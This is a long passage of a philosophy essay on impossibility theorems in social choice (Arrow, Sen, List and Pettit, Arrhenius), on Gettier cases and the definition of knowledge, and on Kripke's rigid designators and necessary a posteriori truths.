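Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives. Majority voting on each pair fails only the social ordering condition, as Condorcet's cycle shows, and letting voter 1 decide everything fails only the ban on dictators. If there are only two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all five.

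### A proof by decisive groups

*Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (Starr and Moon 2010) gives a proof that follows Amartya Sen's. A group is *decisive* if, for every pair of alternatives *x* and *y*, society ranks *x* above *y* whenever everyone in the group does, whatever other people think. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

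1. *Power over one pair spreads to all pairs.* Suppose that society ranks A above B whenever everyone in group G does and everyone else ranks B above A. Consider a profile in which everyone in G ranks A above B and B above C. Everyone else ranks B above both A and C, and may rank A and C in any order. Society ranks A above B, by our supposition, and B above C, by weak Pareto. So it ranks A above C. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank A and C, and we said nothing about how people outside G rank them. G therefore gets its way on A over C whatever anyone else thinks. Similar reasoning lets us replace A with another alternative, and by making such replacements repeatedly we can reach every pair. So G is decisive.
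2. *A decisive group contains a smaller one.* Split a decisive group into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Let everyone in G₁ rank the alternatives A, B, C, everyone in G₂ rank them B, C, A, and everyone else rank them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so society does too. Now either society ranks A above C or it does not. If it does, G₁ has won on that pair against everyone else, so by the first step G₁ is decisive. If it does not, society ranks C at least as high as A. Since it ranks B above C, it also ranks B above A. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so G₂ is decisive.
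3. *One person is left.* Start with the whole population and keep splitting. Since the population is finite, we eventually reach a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator.

The profile in the second step is Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of single voters.

Nobody disputes the theorem. In 1957, Julian Blau found a mistake in Arrow's original statement of it, which Arrow corrected in a new edition in 1963, and logicians have since verified the theorem with proof checkers. People disagree about whether a good method of collective choice has to satisfy Arrow's conditions. In the 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow called them value judgments that people could question.

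### Dropping a condition

We can drop unrestricted domain if we know enough about people's preferences in advance. Suppose the alternatives are a low, a medium and a high tax rate, and each voter has a favorite rate and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. The median voter's favorite then beats every other alternative. Condorcet's voters do not have such preferences. Someone with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle alternative last, but each of Condorcet's alternatives is some voter's last choice, so none of them can be the middle one. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves this as an exercise.

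On many political questions, people's preferences do not fit a single ordering of the options along a line. Arrow mentioned a choice before Congress between no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools. Someone who wanted aid for both might prefer no aid to aid for public schools only, and would then rank the middle option last.

Cycles may still be uncommon. Three voters can rank three alternatives without ties in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. The proportion grows with the number of voters and alternatives. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from the assumption that all profiles are equally likely can make cycles much rarer. There is also some evidence that people's preferences become closer to single-peaked after they discuss an issue.

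Social ordering may seem easier to give up. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a society is not a person and need not have consistent preferences. Arrow later answered that without consistent preferences, a choice can depend on the order of the votes. In Condorcet's example, whoever sets the agenda chooses the outcome. If the group votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

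One compromise requires consistency only of strict preferences, not of ties. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this replaces the dictator with an oligarchy. Society prefers *x* to *y* whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch prefers *y* to *x*. If everyone is an oligarch, any two people who disagree about a pair of alternatives produce a tie. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) notes that even much weaker consistency requirements lead to results like Arrow's if we keep independence and unrestricted domain.

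Few people want to drop weak Pareto, since without it a rule could impose the same ranking whatever anyone wanted. But Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto can conflict with personal freedom. Suppose there is one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each may decide whether to read it, the social ranking must put nobody reading it above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto requires the social ranking to do the same, which creates a cycle.

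### Independence and the case for more information

Independence has drawn the most criticism. The best-known voting rule that violates it is the Borda count, which gives each candidate points for their place on each ballot. With four candidates, a first place might earn four points, a second three, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters. One ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

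Arrow defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives with the case of a candidate who dies after the polls close. Arrow wrote that we should cross out the dead candidate's name and choose among the rest. But this example changes the list of candidates while the voters' preferences stay the same. It does not directly support the condition used in the theorem, which concerns different preferences over a fixed list.

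Arrow later defended the independence condition by saying that nobody can observe preferences among alternatives that are not available. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames logical positivism for leading Arrow to impose independence, and thinks it did great harm to welfare economics. Arrow's defense does not cover every case the condition applies to. As the political theorist Gerry Mackie pointed out, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether, as a group, they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in 2000. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and officials could observe how people ranked him as easily as they could the other two.

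A better argument for independence is that rules that violate it give people a reason to vote dishonestly, as the first voter in the Borda example could do. Borda is said to have replied that his method was meant for honest people. Under Borda's method, a candidate can also lose despite being able to beat every rival in a two-way vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) illustrates this with a simplified American election in which 51% of voters prefer Gore to Bush, and nearly everyone prefers Gore to Nader. Bush wins the Borda count because hardly any of Gore's supporters rank Bush below second, while many of Bush's supporters put Gore third. Whether this is a fault depends on whether we want the majority's favorite or a candidate with broad support.

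We could also ask people for more than a ranking. Suppose we can measure how much each of Condorcet's voters would gain from each alternative:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

A utilitarian would add up the gains and choose B. But if we cannot compare one person's units with another's, we could just as well multiply voter 3's numbers by ten, and C would win with 103. Sen proved that, for this reason, measuring the strength of preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare welfare between people. If we can, several rules become available, including adding up welfare and, following John Rawls, giving priority to the worst off.

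Arrow restated the theorem as a result about what follows "if we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". He thought such comparisons had no meaning. That is hard to believe of all of them, since we can tell that a person with a broken leg needs the only taxi more than a person who is tired of walking. Finer comparisons are much harder, and if a government relied on them, it would have to decide who makes them, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

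Some voting methods use grades instead of rankings. In approval voting, people mark each candidate as acceptable or not, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. With more grades, we can rank candidates by their median grade. These methods satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if we restate the conditions for grades. The social ranking of two candidates depends only on the grades those two receive, and the overall ranking never contains a cycle. However, a candidate whom most voters prefer can lose. If three voters grade A 5, 2 and 1 out of 5, and B 4, 1 and 5 respectively, the first two prefer A, but B has the higher median. The grades must also mean roughly the same thing to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people's standards can differ widely, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

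### Whether there is a will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used Arrow's theorem to argue that voting can't reveal what the people want. Riker still favored elections, because they let voters remove officials. In outline, the argument is:

1. No rule for combining preferences satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.
2. If there were such a thing as the will of the people, some rule that satisfies the conditions would reveal it.
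3. So there is no such thing.

The second line, the bridging premise, is too strong. The theorem shows that no rule works for every possible profile, but some rule may still work for the profile we have. If 90% of voters prefer a new bridge to every alternative, it seems perverse to deny that the people want the bridge just because they might have had cyclical preferences. Likewise, a person may have a definite will on some questions and be hopelessly torn on others.

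Riker also claimed that cycles had occurred at important moments in American history, including the struggle over slavery before the Civil War. Mackie examined these examples in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence did not support them. This historical dispute matters because Riker's conclusion is much weaker if cycles hardly ever happen.

Another of Riker's arguments, which does not need Arrow's theorem, is that reasonable voting methods can choose different winners from the same ballots, as in the stylized election where Gore wins every two-way vote and Bush wins the Borda count. In such a case it may be arbitrary to call either result *the* will of the people. This is a good reason to be modest about close or complicated elections, but it does not make democracy incoherent.

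### Combining judgments

Similar problems arise when a group has to decide what is true. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
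| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can vote on the premises and find the defendant liable, or vote on the conclusion and find the defendant not liable. Such a conflict can arise even when everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase, even though a majority accepts each premise.

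List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, give everyone equal weight, decide each proposition by the same method from people's votes on that proposition alone, and always produce complete and consistent judgments for the group. As with Arrow's theorem, one way out is to limit the combinations of judgments that the procedure must accept. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority judgments are consistent if we can line people up so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it.

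The theorem bears on whether a court, a company or a profession can have beliefs of its own. A survey might find that most philosophers accept each premise of a valid argument but most reject its conclusion, even though no individual philosopher is inconsistent. "What philosophers believe" would then be an inconsistent set of views.

### Arrhenius on population ethics

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems about which populations would be better than others. They develop an argument that Derek Parfit published in 1984. Suppose we can measure how well a life goes, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and compare three populations:

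- *A*: one million people at level 100.
- *B*: the same million people at level 101, and 200 million others at level 1.
- *Z*: the same 201 million people as in B, all at level 2.

B seems better than A, since it is better for everyone in A and the additional people have lives worth living. Z seems better than B, since it has perfect equality and a higher total (402 million instead of 301 million). So if "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. But everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, and most people find it hard to accept that this is better than a million wonderful lives. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

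Someone who cares about average welfare can deny that B is better than A, because the average falls from 100 to about 1.5. But this view has the ugly consequence that adding one person in torment, at level −100, would be better than adding the 200 million people whose lives are worth living, because it would hardly lower the average of A. In theorems published from 2000 onward, Arrhenius replaced the claim that B is better than A with much weaker assumptions, such as one that rules out preferring the person in torment. These weaker assumptions still lead to a contradiction when combined with other modest ones.

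Philosophers have responded to Arrhenius's theorems in several ways. Total utilitarians accept the repugnant conclusion, and in 2021 a group of 29 scholars argued that a theory need not avoid it to be adequate. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned whether "better than" is transitive. Others say that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. The theorems don't show which response is right, but anyone who proposes a new theory can use them to find which assumptions it violates.

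### Why these theorems last

People usually resist a philosophical argument by rejecting one of its premises. This does not work against an impossibility theorem, which concludes only that at least one premise must be rejected. Utilitarians and their critics can both accept Arrhenius's proofs, just as supporters of the Borda count and supporters of majority voting can both accept Arrow's. The theorems resemble what Frances calls Conditional claims, but anyone can check their proofs, while many Conditional claims depend on judgments that specialists may not share.

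The theorems leave the original questions open and apply only where their exact conditions hold. In 2011 Samir Okasha argued that Arrow's theorem threatens the rational choice of scientific theories, with simplicity, scope and fit to the data in place of voters. But unrestricted domain may not hold in this case, because voters can change their minds, while it is less clear that the ranking of the same theories by simplicity could be different. Researchers are now using social choice theory to study how to combine conflicting human feedback when training AI systems, and *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves an Arrow-style theorem for decisions based on a sample of a population.

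A formal condition can also easily be stricter than the idea behind it. Arrow let people submit only rankings in order to exclude measurements of utility, but this excluded grades too, which don't require such measurements. In a 2012 interview, he described a system in which voters call candidates good or bad, and said it was "not included in my theorem".

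## Gettier cases and the definition of knowledge

Edmund Gettier's argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief, like Arrow's theorem, shows that certain assumptions cannot all be true. In Gettier's case, though, most philosophers think they know which assumption is false. Van Inwagen and Chalmers both use the case as a model of philosophers agreeing that a claim is false.

The definition concerns knowing that something is so, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to swim. In its usual form, *S* knows that *P* if and only if:

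1. *P* is true,
2. *S* believes that *P*, and
3. *S* is justified in believing that *P*.

Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. Someone who has no opinion about whether it is raining does not know that it is. The third condition, justification, excludes lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and is sure for no reason that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does. A belief is justified if the person has good enough grounds for it, even if they could not defend it in an argument. Most people know that 5 + 5 = 10 but would struggle to prove it.

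### Gettier's two cases

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) argues in three pages that justification, truth and belief are not sufficient for knowledge. Gettier found versions of the definition in recent books by Roderick Chisholm and by Ayer, who wrote of having "the right to be sure".

In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the company is going to hire Smith, who doesn't know that he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion is true, and he has good grounds for it, but he does not seem to know it.

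In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith also has a friend, Brown, and has no idea where Brown is. He picks Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk at random and, for each place, deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is there. Each conclusion follows from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. So the conclusion about Barcelona is true, but again Smith does not seem to know it.

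Applied to the first case, the argument is:

1. A person can be justified in believing something false.
2. If a person is justified in believing *P*, correctly deduces *Q* from *P*, and accepts *Q* as a result, then the person is justified in believing *Q*.
3. Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, although this is false.
4. So Smith is justified in believing that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
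5. This belief is true.
6. Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
7. So a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

Gettier explicitly assumed the first two lines. Many earlier philosophers would have rejected line 1, because they thought knowledge had to follow from self-evident premises. According to the lecture notes *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"*, Gettier's problem could arise only after philosophers had abandoned that ideal. Few want to restore it, since Smith's evidence is as good as most of the evidence we rely on every day. A few philosophers hold that no false belief is justified. They can keep the definition, but they have to say that Smith is not justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, while someone with the same evidence may be justified if Jones does own one.

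Line 2 is harder to reject. A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as the premise, so it would be odd if Smith lost his justification by drawing it. Rejecting line 2 also wouldn't help much, because some similar cases involve no deduction.

That leaves line 6, the verdict about the case. Gettier thought the verdict was clear and defended it in one sentence, on the grounds that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he knows nothing about.

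### Older cases and the "traditional" definition

Dharmottara, an Indian philosopher writing around 770, described a traveler who is looking for water on a hot day and mistakes a mirage for it. On reaching the spot, the traveler finds water under a rock. In the 1920s Russell gave the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes both, along with a case by the fourteenth-century Italian philosopher Peter of Mantua in which you see Plato running, mistake him for Socrates, and conclude that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact also running, but in Rome.

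Gettier wrote only that Plato seemed to consider defining knowledge as something like justified true belief in one dialogue and perhaps to accept such a definition in another. Popular accounts often go further and say that Gettier overturned a definition philosophers had accepted since Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the definition's wide acceptance "a bit of a convenient fiction", since the people who spelled it out in the twentieth century were mainly its critics. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to British discussions of the 1940s and 1950s.

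The history does not affect Gettier's argument, which, if it succeeds, refutes the definition regardless of who held it. But the history weakens Ballantyne's case for calling the result substantive, which rested on the claim that philosophers had believed the definition for centuries.

### Attempts to repair the definition

One simple repair, which deals with both of Gettier's cases, is to require that *S* did not infer the belief from anything false. But suppose James is sitting in a park and sees what looks exactly like a dog in a field. It is a robot, though James has never heard of such things. A real dog is in the field a few feet from the robot, out of James's sight. James believes, truly and with good reason, that there is a dog in the field, but he does not seem to know it. His belief still meets the new requirement, because he formed it by looking and did not infer it from anything.

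In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed, roughly, that *S* knows that *P* only if the fact that *P* causes *S* to believe it. The real dog did not cause James's belief, and the coins in Smith's pocket did not cause Smith's. In 1976, however, Goldman published a case that his earlier theory could not handle, and credited it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through a county where, unknown to him, pranksters have put up dozens of facades that look just like barns from the road. He looks at the only real barn in the county and thinks, "That's a barn." The barn causes his belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have thought the same about any of the facades.

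Henry's case is also a problem for the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. His eyesight is excellent, so his belief seems to come from a reliable process. We could reply that looking from a car is not a reliable way to identify barns in that county. But then we need a rule for how narrowly to describe the process, because it is perfectly reliable if we describe it as looking at that particular building.

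Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson suggested in 1969 that knowledge is justified true belief with no *defeaters*, which are truths that would destroy the person's justification if the person learned them. Henry's belief has a defeater, since he would lose his justification if he heard about the facades. But Lehrer and Paxson saw that this simple version excludes too much. Suppose we watch Tom Grabit hide a library book under his coat and walk out. Unknown to us, Tom's mother has said that he was far away that day and that his identical twin was in the library. The fact that she said this is a defeater, because learning it would destroy our justification for blaming Tom. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so we surely still know that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson therefore had to separate misleading defeaters from genuine ones, and critics found counterexamples to how they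 did it.

Other philosophers looked at what the person would have believed if things had been different. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that *S* knows that *P* only if *S* would not have believed *P* if *P* had been false. Kripke replied with a version of Henry's case where the real barn is red and all the facades are green. If there had been no red barn in front of Henry, he would not have thought there was one. But if there had been no barn, he might have seen a green facade and thought it was a barn. So on Nozick's condition, Henry can know there is a red barn in front of him without knowing there is a barn.

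Ernest Sosa reversed the condition in 1999. A belief is *safe* if, in every nearby possible situation in which *S* believes that *P*, *P* is true. This explains why we can know that no demon is deceiving us about everything, provided that no such thing could easily have happened. Juan Comesaña objects with a case about a Halloween party. Judy gives all the guests correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the hosts will move the party so that he can't find it. Michael never comes. One guest nearly wears a realistic Michael costume but changes his mind. After talking to Judy, this guest seems to know where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false.

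A defender of safety can answer that the situation in which he wears the costume is not near enough to count. But the defender then has to explain what "near" means, and Timothy Williamson, who accepts a safety condition, admits that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether the belief is safe. If so, safety can't be part of a definition of knowledge.

### Zagzebski's recipe

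By 1983 the counterexamples and repairs filled a book by Robert Shope. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), Linda Zagzebski explained why so many of the repairs had failed. Suppose someone defines knowledge as justified true belief plus some further condition X. To refute the definition:

1. Find a case in which a belief is justified and meets condition X but is false.
2. Change the case so that the belief is true by luck, and leave everything else alone.

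Alvin Plantinga had held that knowledge requires a person's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. Zagzebski imagined Mary, who has good eyesight and sees a man in the living room. She takes him for her husband, but he is her husband's brother, who looks very much like him. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is justified but false. Zagzebski then supposed that the husband is also in the living room, somewhere Mary can't see him. This makes her belief true, but she knows no more than she did before.

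The recipe works only if a belief can be justified and meet condition X while being false. It works against the ban on false premises, since the robot dog could have been alone in the field, and against reliability, since good eyesight sometimes misleads us. It doesn't work against the other repairs, because a false belief can't meet their conditions. If *P* is false, there is no fact that *P* to cause the belief, and the truth that *P* is false is a defeater. A safe belief must also be true, since the actual situation counts as a nearby one. Philosophers had to find other objections to those theories, such as the cases of Tom Grabit's mother and the Halloween party.

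Zagzebski therefore did not prove that knowledge has no definition, and some later definitions are designed to avoid her recipe for counterexamples. Sosa compares a believer with an archer. One gust of wind may blow a skillful shot off course, and a second may blow it back onto the target. The shot then hits the target, but not *because* it was skillful. For Sosa, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill, and Smith's belief was not true for that reason. The barn case is harder for this definition, since Henry does seem to reach a true belief by using his eyes well. Sosa accepts that Henry knows there is a barn there, but says that he lacks a better, more reflective kind of knowledge.

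Williamson drew a more radical conclusion in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), arguing that philosophers should stop trying to analyze knowledge. Everything red is colored, but nobody can complete the definition "red is colored plus…" without mentioning red again. Similarly, knowledge may require true belief without being true belief plus something else. Williamson proposed using knowledge to explain other things, such as evidence, which he held to be whatever a person knows. He had no short proof that knowledge can't be analyzed, and argued mainly that we understand evidence and belief better if we start from knowledge. The failed analyses since 1963 fit his view, but they also fit the view that the right analysis is complicated or still undiscovered.

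### Philosophers who reject the verdict

Brian Weatherson asked in 2003 why a verdict about an odd case should outweigh a good theory. We sometimes keep the theory and reject the verdict. When people counted whales as fish, biologists did not look for a definition of "fish" that covered whales. The justified true belief account of knowledge is short and systematic and gives the right answer in nearly every case, while many of its replacements are complicated and seem designed around particular examples. Weatherson therefore thought that our verdicts about Gettier's cases might be mistakes, and that perhaps we should have tried to explain why people make them.

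This is a serious argument against the more elaborate repairs. It is less effective against Sosa's account, which is about as simple as the old definition and agrees with Gettier about Smith. The comparison with whales also makes Weatherson's case look stronger than it is. Biologists had found that whales resemble other mammals in ways that explain a great deal about them, but nobody has shown that Smith's belief about the coins has much in common with ordinary knowledge, apart from meeting the three conditions.

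Stephen Hetherington holds that Smith does know, but only just. He thinks knowledge can be better or worse, and that Smith's is so poor that he nearly lacked it. In his view, we go wrong by inferring "he does not know" from "he could easily have failed to know". That inference is bad, since someone who nearly missed a train still caught it, but it isn't the only reason to deny that Smith knows. Smith's evidence was all about Jones and had nothing to do with why his belief was true. If someone later told Smith what had happened, he would probably not say that he had known all along. Hetherington can answer that we expect too much of the word "know", but he would then need to explain why we should use it so generously here.

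### Experiments on the verdict

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested whether people outside philosophy share the verdict that the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge. They told students at Rutgers University about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to him, someone has stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the 66 Western students, 74% said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car. The figure was 43% for the 23 East Asian students and 39% for the 23 students with family origins in the Indian subcontinent. If the verdict depended on culture in this way, philosophers could hardly treat it as data about knowledge itself.

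Between 2013 and 2015, Jennifer Nagel and colleagues, Hamid Seyedsayamdost, and Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan all looked for the difference between East Asian and Western participants and did not find it. Kim and Yuan used the same story as the original study, word for word, with about two and a half times as many East Asian participants. In a group as small as the original 23, a handful of unusual answers can produce a large gap.

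Edouard Machery, Stich and others then compared the United States, Japan, Brazil and India, using two Gettier cases, a clear case of knowledge and a clear case of false belief. They found that people in all four countries shared the verdict, at least when the researchers asked in certain ways. Machery, Stich and colleagues extended the work to 24 sites and 17 languages in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. In their story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, has not come home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. The researchers first asked participants to say yes or no to whether Paul knew that his wife was in a hospital. They later asked whether he knew or only "thought he knew", because people sometimes say "he knew" when they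 mean that he felt sure.

The researchers recruited 2,838 people and analyzed responses from 2,230. They excluded anyone who had misread the story or who thought Paul's belief unjustified, because those people would not be judging a justified true belief. On the yes-or-no question, men and women answered alike. People who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to deny that Paul knew. People in 15 of the other countries were also more likely to deny it than people in France. The odds of denying it were 4.5 times as high in Brazil as in France, so if half of the French participants had denied it, about 82% of similar Brazilians would have. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* describes verdicts on Gettier cases as robust, with negligible variation between demographic groups. "Negligible" fits the result for gender better than the differences between countries,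 although people in different countries can still share a tendency to different degrees.

A different doubt is about which cases produce the verdict. In one experiment, Peter leaves his watch on a table, and while he showers, a burglar steals it and leaves an identical one. The standard verdict is that Peter doesn't know that there is a watch on the table, but 72% of the 47 people who first judged the case said that he did. In a later British study, *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, 72% of 132 people said the same. Turri concludes in *Knowledge Judgments in "Gettier" Cases* that philosophers have given one name to a mixture of examples, some obviously ignorance and others obviously knowledge.

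John Turri and two colleagues had also found that people were as ready to attribute knowledge in a case like Henry's, where lookalikes surround the real thing, as in an ordinary case. *Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt, Wagge and many collaborators, 2024) tested this with 4,724 people in 19 regions and found that participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases. The difference varied between the three stories and was smallest for the one from Turri's original experiment.

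These results do not rescue the definition, because Paul's case is still a good counterexample. They matter more for the attempts to repair it. Philosophers rejected the causal and reliability theories largely because of Henry's case, and if Henry does know, they gave up those theories too easily. The robot dog case would still count against the reliability theory, but not against a causal theory.

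### The 2020 survey

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked whether the right analysis of knowledge is justified true belief, some other analysis, or none. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 23.6% of the 1,025 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned toward justified true belief, 32.2% another analysis and 30.6% no analysis. With nearly a quarter of respondents favoring justified true belief, it is hard to say that Gettier refuted that definition, though people often call the result settled.

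But the survey had no question about Gettier's cases, and respondents could choose "justified true belief" for several reasons. Some presumably follow Weatherson or Hetherington. Others may agree that Smith does not know but deny that he is justified, so they reject Gettier's first assumption and not his verdict. Others may have chosen the definition as a good approximation, much as Gutting thinks it a sound characterization within limits, or because their own view adds only a small condition to it. We can't tell from the survey how large each group is.

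Most respondents were also not epistemologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that epistemologists almost universally accept that the definition has counterexamples. The survey slightly and indirectly supports this. Support for justified true belief rises by about two points after correcting for gender and for the overrepresentation of epistemologists and metaphysicians, which suggests that people in those fields chose it slightly less often than others did. But the shift is small, and the correction for gender may account for part of it.

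The definition, Gettier's two assumptions about justification, and his verdict on Smith clearly cannot all be true. It is slightly less certain that the definition is the one to give up, because that conclusion depends on the verdict on Smith, which a few able philosophers reject and for which Gettier offered little argument. Even so, the conclusion is close to settled among specialists. The verdict on Paul's case has held up under better tests than the test that first cast doubt on it, and anyone who rejects such verdicts must say that Smith knows something he got right by accident. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for the definition, and nearly as many now think that knowledge has no analysis as think that it has a different one.

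## Kripke's necessary truths known by experience

Before 1970 most philosophers assumed that if we can learn a truth only from experience, it could have been false. Kripke gave examples of such truths that, he argued, could not have been false. For some of these examples his argument needs only a short proof, while for others it also needs verdicts about imagined situations, as Gettier's argument does.

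### The older view

According to *Kripke on Modality*, nearly all philosophers before Kripke thought that analytic truths are a priori and that a priori truths are necessary. Most also believed the reverse, so they took the three terms to apply to the same truths. The positivists explained this by tracing all necessity to rules of language. Kant had held that some necessary truths are synthetic, but even he thought that all necessary truths are a priori.

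In *Naming and Necessity*, the published version of his 1970 lectures, Kripke suggested why people had confused necessity with the a priori. If something is true in every possible situation, it seems we could discover this by going through the situations in our heads. And if we know something without looking at the world, it seems it can't depend on how the world happens to be.

Kripke thought it wasn't obvious that all necessary truths are a priori, or that all a priori truths are necessary. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had then proved or refuted. If the conjecture is true, it is necessary, because simple arithmetic shows that 4, 6, 8 and each later even number is such a sum, and the facts of arithmetic could not have been different. But it doesn't follow that anyone could know the conjecture a priori. It might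 have no proof, and a finite mind can't check every number. So even if the necessary truths and the a priori truths turned out to be the same, someone would have to argue for this.

### Names as rigid designators

Frege and Russell had treated an ordinary name as equivalent to a description, so that "Aristotle" might mean "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Kripke's *modal argument* against this view is:

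1. If "Aristotle" meant "the last great philosopher of antiquity", then "Aristotle was the last great philosopher of antiquity" would be necessary, since it would mean only that the last great philosopher of antiquity was just that.
2. But this sentence is contingent. Aristotle might have died as a child, and someone else would then have been the last great philosopher of antiquity.
3. So "Aristotle" does not mean "the last great philosopher of antiquity".

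The same argument works for other descriptions of what Aristotle did. Kripke concluded that a name is a *rigid designator*, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. By his test, "the U.S. President in 1970" is not rigid because someone other than Nixon might have been President then, but "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else could have been Nixon, though Nixon might have had a different name.

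Some philosophers objected that we can't talk about Nixon in another possible world unless we can recognize him there. Kripke replied that when we suppose Nixon lost the election, we stipulate that we are talking about Nixon. We don't look at the possible world through a telescope and then work out who is who.

Michael Dummett defended descriptions differently, using Russell's idea of scope. "The last great philosopher of antiquity might have died as a child" is true if we first pick out the person who fits the description and then ask what might have happened to him. Dummett suggested that names might be descriptions that we always read this way. Kripke answered that "Aristotle was fond of dogs" contains no "might", so it leaves no room for a difference in scope. We can still ask whether the sentence would have been true if history had gone differently, and the answer depends on Aristotle's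 feelings about dogs, not on those of whoever would then have been the last great philosopher of antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* (2006), this reply persuaded most readers, though some philosophers still defend more sophisticated versions of Dummett's idea.

A simpler defense of description theories is to add the word "actual" to the description. "The actual last great philosopher of antiquity" picks out Aristotle even when we describe a situation in which he died young, so the description is rigid too. The modal argument therefore doesn't refute every description theory.

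Kripke's other well-known argument does apply to descriptions with "actual". Suppose all most people have heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he stole the proof from an obscure friend called Schmidt. If "Gödel" referred to whoever actually proved the theorem, these people would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they would be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. On his account, a name refers to someone because speakers have passed it along in a chain that goes back to when that person received it. This also explains how someone can talk about Steven Weinberg while knowing only that he was a famous physicist, which is true of many people.

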